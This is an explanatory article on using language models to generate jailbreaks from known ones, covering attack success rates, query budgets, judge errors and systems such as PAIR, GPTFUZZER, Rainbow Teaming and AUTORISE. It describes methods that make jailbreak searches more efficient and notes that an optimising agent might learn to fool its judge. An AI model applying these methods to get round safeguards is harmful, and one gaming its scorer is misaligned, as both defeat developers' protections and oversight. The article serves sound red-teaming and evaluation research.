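# Using Language Models to Generate New Jailbreaks from Known Ones

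## Jailbreaks, safeguards and how attacks are scored

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developer's safeguards are meant to block. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the first iPhone in 2007, whose owners broke the manufacturer's restrictions to install other software. People wrote the early jailbreaks for language models by hand and copied them from one another. A language model can now do part of that work by proposing new jailbreaks based on existing ones. A program then tests them and returns the results to the model. Attackers can use this method to obtain harmful help, and developers can use it to find weak points first. How much it helps either group has to be measured, and success rates in this field are easy to misread.

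### Refusal training and guards

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, some of it about harmful things, which gives it no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on harmful requests paired with the refusals they want, which makes such refusals more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model to predict which reply people prefer. They then reward the language model for replies that the second model scores highly. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classes both methods as model-level defences because they change the model itself. Both make the model much less likely to comply with requests like those in its training, but it may still comply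 with requests that look different.

A guard is a separate classifier that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. An input guard checks the request before it reaches the model, and an output guard checks the reply before it reaches the user. A guard typically computes a score and blocks anything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also turns away more harmless users. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "defence-in-depth" for combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage. Because an attacker faces the model and all its safeguards at once, the term "target model" covers them together.

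### What counts as a jailbreak

Some jailbreaks work on a single question, while a universal jailbreak works on many, with the attacker changing only the harmful question each time. The difference is mostly in effort, since someone with fifty harmful questions and no universal jailbreak has to search fifty times. Published success rates often don't show which kind of jailbreak was used. A rate of 80% over 100 questions can come from eighty separate jailbreaks or from one that worked on eighty questions.

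Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though writers sometimes confuse the two. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the hostile instruction is planted in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Training a model to refuse harmful questions does little against prompt injection, because the planted instruction may ask for something ordinary, like forwarding a file, and the problem is who gave it. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts, but such figures do not apply to jailbreaks.

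### Attacker, target and judge

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that testers traditionally did this for qualitative information, where one harmful reply is enough to prove that a failure exists. Testers now also use red-teaming to produce numbers, which they cite to claim that one model is safer than another or one attack is stronger. Those claims need much more evidence than a single example.

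An automated test has three roles. The attacker, which may be a person or a language model, writes the attempts. The target replies. The judge looks at the harmful goal and the reply and decides whether the attempt succeeded. A judge can be a person, a rule that searches for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a language model with written scoring instructions. Its scores can be used to guide the attacker during the search and to calculate the published success rate at the end.

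Guards and judges can be the same kind of software. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) used Llama Guard 3, a classifier built as a safeguard, as its judge. A tester who used the same classifier with the same threshold as both output guard and judge would learn almost nothing, because the judge would score every reply that passed the guard as harmless.

Most of the attacks that matter for commercial models assume black-box access, meaning the attacker sends requests and sees only the text that comes back. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three commercial models this way, without access to their weights or the probabilities they assign to each word. A white-box attacker can use these internals, which in practice requires a model whose weights are available.

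### Three rates

A test starts from a list of goals, the harmful requests that the attacker tries to get answered. The phrase "attack success rate" then has two common meanings:

Per attempt: successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Per goal: goals with at least one successful attempt ÷ all goals

Success rates can be calculated per attempt or per goal, and in both cases a success is whatever the judge counted as one. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at each of 50 goals, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 15 goals. The success rate is 3% per attempt and 30% per goal. Both are correct, and papers report both under the same name. Franco divides by attempts, while *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) divides by goals.

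A high success rate is also weak evidence about safety if answering most of the test requests wouldn't clearly break the developer's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a published benchmark with the OpenAI policy they were supposed to breach. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was plainly allowed for two.

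A defender also needs the benign refusal rate:

Benign refusal rate: harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests

Without a test on harmless requests, the attack success rate is trivial to lower, because a target that refuses everything scores zero. A milder version of this problem appeared in Franco's comparison, where one model gave a non-empty reply to 91% of the adversarial prompts and another to only 56%. An empty reply can't count as harmful, so part of the second model's advantage came from answering less often. Only a test on harmless requests could show whether it also answers ordinary users less often.

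### Why the query budget matters

The query budget is the number of requests an attacker may send to the target for each goal. Let each attempt at a goal succeed with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success, which is the expected per-goal rate if every goal has the same p, is

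1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Within each row, the attack's success rate per attempt stays the same and only the number of attempts changes. An attack with a 63% per-goal rate after 1,000 attempts succeeds one-fiftieth as often per attempt as one with a 40% per-goal rate after ten.

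Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a result by Huang and colleagues, who had reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one and concluded that theirs was more effective. The 89% was based on 392 sampled replies per goal, while the 31% was based on one. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues then took the unmodified requests from another published benchmark, without any jailbreak, and sampled 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model. At least one reply counted as successful for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original benchmark had reached 88% on that model. Different judges scored the two results, so the five-point gap means little, but repeated sampling may account for most of the jailbreak's apparent success.

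Changing how many replies each attack gets can even reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues ran two attacks on the open-weight model Vicuna. When the first attack got up to 25 replies per goal and the second got one, the first succeeded 64% of the time and the second 32%. When both got five, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The first attack also lost four of its five parallel searches, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of replies alone. The sensible remedy is to give the unmodified request as many tries as the attack, and to report success rates at several reply budgets.

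The formula can be badly wrong when p is an average over goals that differ in difficulty. If every goal has p = 1%, then 100 attempts per goal succeed on about 63% of goals. If one goal in ten has p = 10% and the rest are impossible, the average is still 1%, but no number of attempts can succeed on more than 10% of goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead gives each goal its own success probability, drawn from a distribution fitted to a small number of attempts per goal, and uses that distribution to estimate the success rate with more attempts. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is false when the attacker learns from each refusal, as an attacker model usually does.

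### When the judge is wrong

Everything so far assumed that the judge is right. Now suppose that every attempt fails, and that the judge wrongly reports success on 2% of failed attempts, independently each time. The same formula applies, with the judge's error in place of p. After 100 attempts the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.867

The test will report a jailbreak on about 87% of goals even though nobody has jailbroken the target. The per-attempt rate in the same test would be 2%, which would not look alarming. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that even with a 1% error rate and 50 attempts per goal, about 39.5% of goals would show a false success.

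Real judges can do much worse than 2%. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that reported many jailbreaks, most of which proved on inspection to be refusals. The scoring program had counted them because they quoted the harmful phrase. Nguyen and colleagues scored a family of translation-based attacks with two judges. The attacks succeeded on 96.0% of goals under a rule that only checked that refusal phrases were absent, but on 2.7% when a language model scored the replies with a rubric. For one target, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed had only translated the request back into English.

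How far to trust a reported success depends on how rare real ones are. If a share π of attempts truly succeed, and the judge flags a share η of the real successes and a share φ of the failures, then

share of reported successes that are real = πη ÷ (πη + (1 − π)φ)

*Agentic Security* estimates that, against modern models, common pattern-matching scorers flag roughly 90% of successful attempts (η = 0.9) and 30% of failed ones (φ = 0.3). If 5% of attempts truly succeed (π = 0.05), only about 14% of the reported successes are real. Better safeguards lower π, so an even smaller share of the reported successes are real.

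Judges also make errors in the other direction. In the hand audits of attacks on AI agents in *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), every error was a failed attack scored as a success, though this may not hold elsewhere. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail on half of the goals, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge's errors fall differently on the two systems, their expected scores are 60% and 46%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that one is safer.

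### Re-checking by several judges

Sending every flagged reply to more judges reduces false positives only to the extent that the judges make mistakes on different replies. If a second judge has the same 2% error rate as the first and its mistakes are independent, both wrongly flag the same reply on 0.04% of failed attempts. Over 100 attempts, the false per-goal rate then drops from 87% to about 4%. But if the second judge repeats half of the first one's mistakes, because the same sort of reply misleads both, the joint error is 1% and the false per-goal rate is still 63%.

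Franco used five judge models from five companies and counted a jailbreak only when at least four agreed. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes flagged by the first scorer, depending on the attack and the target, so a uniform discount would not have corrected the single-judge results. The voting rule matters about as much as the panel. For one target, the per-attempt success rate was 10.39% if one vote was enough, 5.76% under the four-vote rule and 1.37% if all five had to agree. Two of the three targets also swapped ranks between the lenient and strict rules.

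There is evidence that judges share their mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on replies to attacks and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. On some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong. Another judge had already flagged all the labelled replies, which makes the sample harder than ordinary output, but flagged replies are what a re-checking panel has to sort. Franco's panel of recent general-purpose models may well do better than the older, specialised judges in that study, but he reports no large-scale human audit that would show whether it does.

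Human labels therefore remain the standard for checking judges. *Breaking the Assumptions* had three annotators check a subset of its judge's labels and settled their disagreements by majority vote. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first. If a search stops at its first flagged reply and that flag is false, re-checking records the goal as a failure, even though a later attempt might have worked. Re-checking also can't recover a success that the first judge missed, because only flagged replies are re-checked.

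## What an attacker model does with known attacks

In many automated attacks, the judge's score for one attempt goes back to the language model that writes the next one. This attacker model writes each new attempt using a harmful goal, some seed examples (known attacks used as a starting point) and a record of earlier attempts with their results. It doesn't need special training, though it may refuse the task. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) used an off-the-shelf chat model, so anything the model learned about the target during a search came from its prompt.

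### The loop

Let g be the goal, L the attack library (the stored collection of known attacks or descriptions of them) and H the history of attempts at this goal. A is the attacker model, T the target model and J the judge. Round t then has four steps:

Propose: aₜ ∼ A(g, Lₜ₋₁, Hₜ₋₁)

Reply: rₜ ∼ T(aₜ)

Score: sₜ = J(g, aₜ, rₜ)

Update: Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + (aₜ, rₜ, sₜ) and Lₜ = U(Lₜ₋₁, aₜ, sₜ)

The sign ∼ means that the model samples its output, so the same inputs can produce different attempts. U is the rule for adding entries to the library or removing them. If the library is too large for one prompt, a program picks a few entries for each round. The loop ends when the judge classifies an attempt as successful or the query budget runs out.

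In PAIR, a system built by Chao and colleagues, the attacker model reads the whole history of attempts, while the target answers each attempt as if it were the first message in a new conversation.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n applies only if the library never changes and the attacker model is never given the history. With feedback, p changes from round to round. It rises if the attacker model uses the replies well, and it can fall if the model keeps retrying an approach that doesn't work. Feedback also makes the judge's mistakes matter more, because a false success added to the library becomes a starting point for later attempts.

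### Three rounds of a word game

Suppose a target model has instructions not to reveal the code word "lantern", and the attacker's goal is to get it. The library holds two seed examples from earlier games with other code words. In one, the player asked about the word's meaning, and in the other, about its spelling. The judge scores a reply 0 if it reveals nothing, 1 if it narrows the possibilities and 2 if a reader could work out the word.

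| Round | What the attacker model tried | What the target replied | Score | What the program stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A direct question | A refusal | 0 | History: the attempt, the refusal and the score. Library: no change |
| 2 | A question about meaning, based on one seed example | That the word names something that gives light | 1 | History: the attempt, the clue and the score. Library: a note that questions about meaning get partial answers |
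| 3 | A question about meaning and spelling together | A description and most of the letters | 2 | History: the attempt, the reply and the score. Library: the successful attempt, as a new entry |

The attempt in round 3 is a recombination because it joins mechanisms from two known attacks. If the game restarts with a new code word, the program clears the history but keeps the library, so the attacker model can begin with the kind of question that took three rounds to find.

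A judge that reported only success or failure would have given rounds 1 and 2 the same score, but the attacker model could still have told them apart by reading the replies. PAIR relies on this, because its judge returns only a yes or no and the program passes both the verdict and the reply to the attacker model.

### Searching without known attacks

An attacker model can also write attempts with no examples and no history. Perez, Huang and colleagues began this way in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They had a large language model write half a million questions for a chatbot, then used a classifier to find offensive replies. About 3.7% of the questions, or 18,444, drew an offensive reply. These were mostly ordinary questions put to a 2022 chatbot, so the rate doesn't show how often unguided sampling would jailbreak a model trained to refuse. Perez and colleagues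 also warn that the attacker model's biases make it ask about some topics much more than others, so even a huge sample can miss a weakness.

Gradient search uses white-box access to the target's internals to calculate which small changes to a string of text would make a compliant reply more probable. It keeps the best changes and repeats, and the resulting strings are often gibberish. Chao and colleagues gave a gradient method about 256,000 queries per goal and PAIR at most 90. On Vicuna, the gradient method succeeded on 56% of 100 goals and PAIR on 88%. PAIR's successes took ten queries on average, but that figure leaves out the goals on which it failed. If each of the 12 failures used all 90 queries, PAIR used about 22 queries per success, still far fewer than 256,000. On Llama 2, PAIR succeeded on only 4% of goals and the gradient method on only 2%.

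Gibberish is also easier to filter. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. In the same experiments on Vicuna, such a filter cut the gradient method's success rate from 56% of goals to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. Neither attack was adapted to the filter, but the comparison shows why a defender can't treat attacks written in ordinary language like strings of odd characters.

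### History: known attacks as examples

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers developed three ways of giving known attacks to an attacker model. They tested these methods largely on models that are now old, such as Vicuna and Llama 2, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. Newer systems still use the methods.

The simplest method is to put known attacks into the prompt as examples. Language models tend to continue a pattern in their input, so a few examples steer the next attempt without retraining. Perez and colleagues did this with their own first batch of half a million questions. For each new question, a program drew five from that batch, favouring those that had produced offensive replies, and added them to the prompt. The new questions drew offensive replies more often and were about as varied as the first batch. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*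 (2024) describes a related method by Mehrabi and colleagues, which keeps replacing the examples as new attacks are scored.

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR against Vicuna with and without the examples. It succeeded on 93% of goals with them and 76% without. The attempts without examples also seemed more direct and less inventive, though that was an informal impression. The same attacker model and target scored 88% in the main experiment, so five points of the 17-point gap could be ordinary variation between runs.

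The experiment probably understates how much known attacks contribute. By 2023 people had published many jailbreaks, and an attacker model may have been trained on some of them. Removing the examples from the prompt doesn't undo that training, so the 76% doesn't measure what a model could do without any exposure to earlier jailbreaks.

PAIR keeps the attempts, replies and scores for one goal, then starts afresh on the next with the same fixed examples. When Chao and colleagues let single searches run past 50 rounds, performance dropped because the attacker model got stuck producing much the same text. Success was most likely in the first or second round, so they ran 30 searches of three rounds each instead of one long one. This result suggests that much of PAIR's success came from good examples and many fresh starts, although Chao and colleagues describe the back-and-forth with the target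 as critical.

Training the attacker model on its successes can narrow the search much further. Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward questions that drew offensive replies. Their most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because the model kept targeting one weakness it had found.

### History: known attacks as a population

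Another approach treats known attacks as a population, which a program alters and selects from over many rounds. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs. It starts with 77 jailbreaks that people had written and posted online, each with a slot for any harmful question. In each round the program picks one, a language model rewrites it or merges it with another, and the target answers the result. The program adds the new text to the population if the judge reports success and discards it otherwise.

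An attacker model can produce working jailbreaks from ones that fail. The 77 originals together got answers to 54 of 100 questions from Llama 2 7B, and on average fewer than one of them worked per question. Yu and colleagues report success rates above 90% on Llama 2 when they started from originals that had failed. So an attacker can still use a known attack that a developer has already blocked as a starting point for new ones.

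These success rates depend on a judge that Yu and colleagues trained, which matched human labels on 96% of replies. They tested it on new questions, but with the same 77 jailbreaks used in its training. That test doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on replies to altered jailbreaks, which are the replies it scores during a search.

A population keeps the texts that worked and a record of how often each led to another success. The program discards the failures, so it can't learn from them. The population can also fill up with descendants of one early success, because the program picks successful texts more often. Yu and colleagues countered this by reducing the reward as a line of descent grew longer and by sometimes going back to an ancestor.

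A more direct remedy is to reserve places for different kinds of attack. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) stored attacks in a grid with ten categories of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. The method adapts a general evolutionary algorithm by using language models to alter the texts, reply as the target and judge the replies (*RainbowPlus*, 2025). In each round, the program takes a text from one cell and has a language model rewrite it to fit another. The judge compares the replies to the new text and to the one already in that cell, and the program keeps whichever text drew the more harmful reply. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to numerical scores partly because a score can reach its maximum, after which the search cannot recognise a better attack.

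After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2 7B, about 92% of the 100 stored texts worked. This percentage covers only the texts kept by a selection process that had discarded most of what the attacker model wrote, so it is not a success rate per attempt or per goal.

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether reusing earlier results helps with a harmless task, finding trivia questions that a small model gets wrong. One version of the search altered questions already in the grid, and the other wrote every question from scratch. The first version filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for the second, and its questions scored higher on average (0.91 against 0.79) and overlapped less in wording. Both versions used the same kind of model and grid, so this is fairly good evidence that reuse itself helps.

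Even a grid can fill up with near-copies, since one text may fit many cells after a small edit. To prevent this, the program rejected about 24% of new texts for being too similar to the text they came from. Without this filter, the share of stored texts that worked rose from 92% to 99%, but a standard measure of overlap in wording also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79.

### History: known attacks as a library of strategies

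The attacker model can also work from descriptions of how attacks operate, which are shorter than the attacks and don't tie the model to the attacks' wording. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) built a collection of these descriptions from two public sets of chatbot conversations. Its researchers took user messages from conversations that a moderation filter had flagged, and kept about 16,850 that drew a harmful reply from a lightly safeguarded model. They read around 200 by hand and wrote definitions of 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled known tactics across the whole set and defined new ones. It found about 105,000 instances of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters by how similar their definitions were.

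The number of clusters, 5,688, depends on how similar two definitions had to be to share a cluster, so it shouldn't be read as a count of separate weaknesses. But the tactics came from people who wanted something from a chatbot and hadn't been asked to test it, whereas collections made by researchers tend to reflect what researchers think of.

A program draws several tactics at random, and the attacker model applies them to the goal to produce an attack. Two classifiers then drop attempts that have drifted off topic or become harmless, before those attempts use any queries. In a test on Vicuna, these filters cut the average number of queries per success from 3.64 to 2.46 and did not change the share of goals for which an attack succeeded.

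*WildTeaming at Scale* also measured how many different successes a method finds. Let qᵢ be the share of goals for which a method finds at least i distinct successful attacks within 30 attempts. The score is the average for one to five attacks:

(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅) ÷ 5

On Vicuna, the method built on mined tactics scored 88.1% and PAIR scored 59.5%, although PAIR was slightly ahead when one success per goal was enough (94.3% against 93.1%). An older evolutionary method that started from human-written jailbreaks scored 19.4%, about what a method would score if it found exactly one attack for nearly every goal. Two attacks counted as distinct if a program rated their texts as sufficiently dissimilar, which is a fairly weak test of whether they are new.

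In this design the program draws tactics at random from a fixed collection, regardless of the target's replies, and it still found more varied attacks than PAIR did with feedback. But a fixed collection goes out of date. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) describes a system that discovers strategies during its own attacks and adds them to a library, so that it can combine them later. Building the library from nothing takes many exchanges between several models, though an attacker who obtains a finished one can skip that work.

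An attacker model can reuse a library of described strategies from one goal to the next, and a strategy may still work on a new target when a particular attack text no longer does. The weakness of this approach is that the attacker model has to turn a description into a new attack each time, and it may write much the same text from two different descriptions.

### Agents that revise the search program

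In all of these systems, researchers wrote the program around the attacker model. The program determined which known attacks the model saw, how the model could combine them, and how many queries each goal received. In 2026, some researchers let a language model rewrite that program as well.

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) gave a coding agent (a language model that can edit and run software) a file containing a complete attack program. In each round, the agent reads the latest results, guesses why some attacks failed, and edits the file. A separate program, which the agent can't change, runs the new version for five minutes and scores it. The agent keeps the edit if the score goes up and otherwise restores the old version. Success rate makes up 60% of the score. The other 40% rewards variety, difference from recent attempts, and successes across many kinds of harm and many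 targets. The agent also keeps notes on what it tried, including the failures.

One experiment tested what the extra freedom adds by comparing three versions of the agent. All three started from the same nine techniques and had 30 rounds against the same commercial model. The first could change only numerical settings, such as how often to use each technique. The second could also add descriptions of new strategies, much as *AutoDAN-Turbo* does. The third could rewrite any part of the program.

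| What the agent could change | Best round: attempts that succeeded | Average over rounds 18 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 55% | 46% |
| Settings and strategy descriptions | 83% | 64% |
| The whole program | 85% | 79% |

The unrestricted agent barely beat the strategy-library agent in its best round, but it stayed near that level while the library agent got worse. The library agent added seven strategies, but each produced unfamiliar attacks for only a round or two, and the variety of its attacks levelled off however many strategy descriptions it had. The unrestricted agent wrote eight new attack generators and changed how the program divided its attempts among kinds of harm. Each generator still combined two or more of the nine original techniques, which suggests that much of the gain came from recombining them better.

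An agent that keeps every edit that raises its score will also keep edits that only fool the judge. Gautam and colleagues first gave the judge a published scoring guide and checked its verdicts against human labels on 1,100 replies from three datasets. On average, a third of the successes the judge reported were false, mostly because it counted replies that discussed a harmful topic without helping. With a new guide that asked whether the reply gave real help, the false share fell to about 9%. If they had kept the first guide, the agent might have spent much of the search learning to make targets discuss harmful topics without giving real help.

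*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to design entire attack systems. The known attacks it starts from are also complete systems, each with its own way of writing and revising attempts. The designer model sees an archive of these systems with their success rates and writes several new ones. A program tries each new system on a small set of goals, tests the best one fully and adds it to the archive. Claudini, another system from 2026, applies automated revision to gradient search.

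Against Llama 2 7B, the best design succeeded on 96% of goals, compared with 60% for the strongest earlier method tested. The verdicts of the judge used for these figures matched those of human reviewers fairly well, but it counted a quarter of the failed replies in the sample they checked as successes. A different judge, which scores the usefulness of harmful replies from 0 to 1, gave the same design an average of 0.58. The scales aren't equivalent, but many of the replies counted in the 96% may have been of limited use to an attacker.

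The designer model relied heavily on existing human work. Yuan and colleagues started it with two existing systems, and when they reran the search without the stronger one, the designs stopped improving after the second generation. The designs also resembled one another. Across ten generations, two well-known kinds of technique appeared every time and another appeared eight times. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the designer model's training data, which includes published research on jailbreaks. They also say its best system did more than recombine the contents of the archive. This may be true, but several of the additions they list come from that published research.

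## How known attacks shorten the search

When Yuan and colleagues took away the stronger of their two starting systems, their search soon stopped improving. Known attacks can therefore make a large difference, but someone has to collect them, test them and work out which ones suit the target. Whether a library of attacks saves effort overall depends mainly on how many goals it is used for.

### Queries per success

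If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and the attacker stops at the first success, the chance of stopping on attempt n is (1 − p)^(n − 1) × p, and the average number of attempts is 1/p. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts takes 1,000 queries per success on average.

Let p₀ be the chance of success per attempt without seed examples and p₁ the chance with them. F is the number of queries spent on building and tuning the library, and G is the number of goals. The expected totals are

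Without a library: G ÷ p₀

With a library: F + G ÷ p₁

In an invented example, p₀ = 0.001, p₁ = 0.02 and F = 10,000. Each goal then takes 1,000 queries without the library and 50 with it.

| Goals | Queries without the library | Queries with the library |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 10,250 |
| 11 | 11,000 | 10,550 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 15,000 |

The library reduces the total effort once the number of goals, G, exceeds F ÷ (1/p₀ − 1/p₁), which here is 10,000 ÷ 950, or about 10.5. Someone with five goals would need less effort without it, even though it makes each attempt twenty times as likely to succeed.

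An attacker who downloads a finished library skips F and needs 250 queries for the same five goals. A universal jailbreak is an extreme case, a library with one entry. F is then the number of queries needed to find that entry, and p₁ is close to 1 for every goal it covers.

Raising p saves the most queries when p is small. Doubling it from 0.001 to 0.002 saves 500 queries per goal, while doubling it from 0.02 to 0.04 saves only 25. So known attacks can save the most effort against targets that are hard to break without them, provided some of them still help there.

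The number of queries a search needs varies widely around its average of 1/p. With p = 0.001, half of all searches end within about 693 queries, but one in twenty needs more than about 3,000, so comparing two single searches can be misleading. The time a search takes also depends on how fast the attacker sends queries. At r requests per hour across all parallel runs, the expected wait is 1/(p × r) hours. Running ten copies of the search cuts the wait to a tenth but leaves the expected number of queries unchanged. A good seed example reduces both because it raises p.

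### Learning what to draw from a library

The method in *WildTeaming at Scale* draws tactics at random. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the US bank Capital One (2026) kept that project's collection but replaced the random draw with a program that learns which combinations work. They used 50,500 harmful goals and 13,311 tactics, which allow over 8 trillion combinations of one goal and two tactics. Their main experiments used one tactic at a time, which leaves about 672 million combinations, far more than the 10,000 attempts in each run.

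The program is a contextual bandit, a name that comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Like a gambler facing many machines, it has to choose between the option that has worked best so far and others that might work better but have hardly been tried. "Contextual" means that the program also receives a description of each option, so it can apply what it learns from one option to similar ones. Here the descriptions are lists of numbers computed from the goal and the tactic, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A failed attempt therefore also lowers the program's estimate for similar combinations of goal and tactic. When Zymet and colleagues swapped in numbers that tracked meaning less well, the program learned more slowly and succeeded less often.

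In each round, the program takes 500 random combinations. For each one, a small neural network estimates the chance of success, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. The program then draws a score at random:

score ∼ N(μ, σ²)

N is the normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The program gives the attacker model the combination with the highest score, and the network updates its estimates from the judge's verdict on the resulting attempt. The program removes a combination after it succeeds once, so it can't raise its success rate by repeating that combination.

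The random draw gives unfamiliar combinations a chance of being tried. Suppose the network gives one combination μ = 0.30 and σ = 0.02, and another μ = 0.20 and σ = 0.15. The second has a lower mean, but it gets the higher score about a quarter of the time because its estimate is much more uncertain. If it then succeeds, its estimate goes up.

Zymet and colleagues trained two versions of the chooser on each of three open-weight targets, one that favoured exploring unfamiliar combinations and one that favoured exploiting those that already looked good. The table gives the number of successes in 10,000 attempts, with the number of different goals they covered in brackets.

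| Target | Random choice | Exploring chooser | Exploiting chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama 3 70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

The exploiting chooser more than doubled the success rate on every target. On Llama 3 70B, it reduced the number of queries per success from 11.4 to 2.2. The exploring chooser increased the number of successes by 35% to 77%.

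The numbers in brackets show a much smaller improvement. The chooser picks the goal as well as the tactic, so it can succeed often by returning to goals that the target answers readily. On Llama 3 70B, the exploiting chooser had five times as many successes as random choice but covered only 22% more goals. It needed 9.5 queries per different goal, compared with 11.6 for random choice and 7.6 for the exploring chooser, which also covered the most goals on the other two targets. The doubled success rate overstates how much the method would help an attacker who wants one particular thing, because that attacker can't switch to an easier goal. That rate is more relevant to a developer who wants many successful attacks as training data.

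A second experiment fixed the goals and let the chooser pick only the tactic. It used 400 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench and allowed up to 150 attempts at each. The method succeeded on all the goals for Mistral 7B and 93.4% of them for Llama 3 70B. The system in *AutoDAN-Turbo* succeeded on 97.6% and 67.2%, respectively, and PAIR on 52.5% and 21.5%.

The rival systems' figures come from an earlier paper, so the comparison mixes separately run experiments. The HarmBench results also omit random choice with 150 attempts, so they don't show how much the chooser adds when the goals are fixed. Random choice might also have done well, since it succeeded on 8.8% of attempts against Llama 3 70B in the first experiment, though that experiment used other goals and a different judge.

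With 150 attempts per goal, an average success rate of 1.8% per attempt could be enough to reach 93.4% of goals. A judge that wrongly marked 2% of failures as successes could produce a similar score without any real successes. Zymet and colleagues used a different judge from the one that had trained the chooser, so the chooser could not learn this judge's particular mistakes. They still list false verdicts from their main judge as a limitation.

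The chooser had also trained for 10,000 attempts before the HarmBench test began. That adds only 25 queries per goal when spread over 400 goals, but 10,000 for an attacker with a single goal. Each run took between 70 and 120 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised processor). An attacker can reuse a trained chooser against other targets to some extent. The exploiting chooser trained on Llama 3 70B succeeded on 55.5% of attempts against Mistral 7B without retraining, almost as many as the 56.7% of a chooser trained on Mistral itself. The chooser trained on Mistral succeeded on 25.4% of attempts against Llama 3 70B, which was nearly three times the rate of random choice but well below the 45.0% of a chooser trained on Llama 3 70B.

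All three targets are now old. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two much newer models on 7,826 harmful goals, using four families of automated attack. A panel of three judge models re-checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Adaptive, iterative attacks accounted for most of the successes, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed. Learning from the target's replies may therefore matter more on current models than on the ones Zymet and colleagues used, but the success rates they reported shouldn't be applied to current models.

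### Many earlier methods or only one

Zymet and colleagues compared two ways of using the same library. To measure what a library itself contributes, researchers have to rerun the search without it. *Claudini* (2026) did this with coding agents that write and improve programs for gradient search.

The agents had to write a program to find a short string of text that makes Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model, produce a random sequence of ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The sequence is meaningless, so the test is harmless. The score is a loss, which falls as the model gives the required sequence a higher probability. In one condition, the agents received 33 published methods and their results, and in the other they received only the standard gradient method that many of the others build on.

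| Model running the agent | Best loss with one earlier method | Best loss with 33 earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

Both agents did far better with the full library than when they started from one method. Part of the difference is a head start, since the strongest method in the library already had a loss of 3.78 without any changes. GPT-5.5 never got that low from one method, so it would have done better by copying the library's best method. With the library, it reached 1.06, well below 3.78, so it also improved on what it was given. Opus 4.6 beat 3.78 even from one method, but it did much better still with the library.

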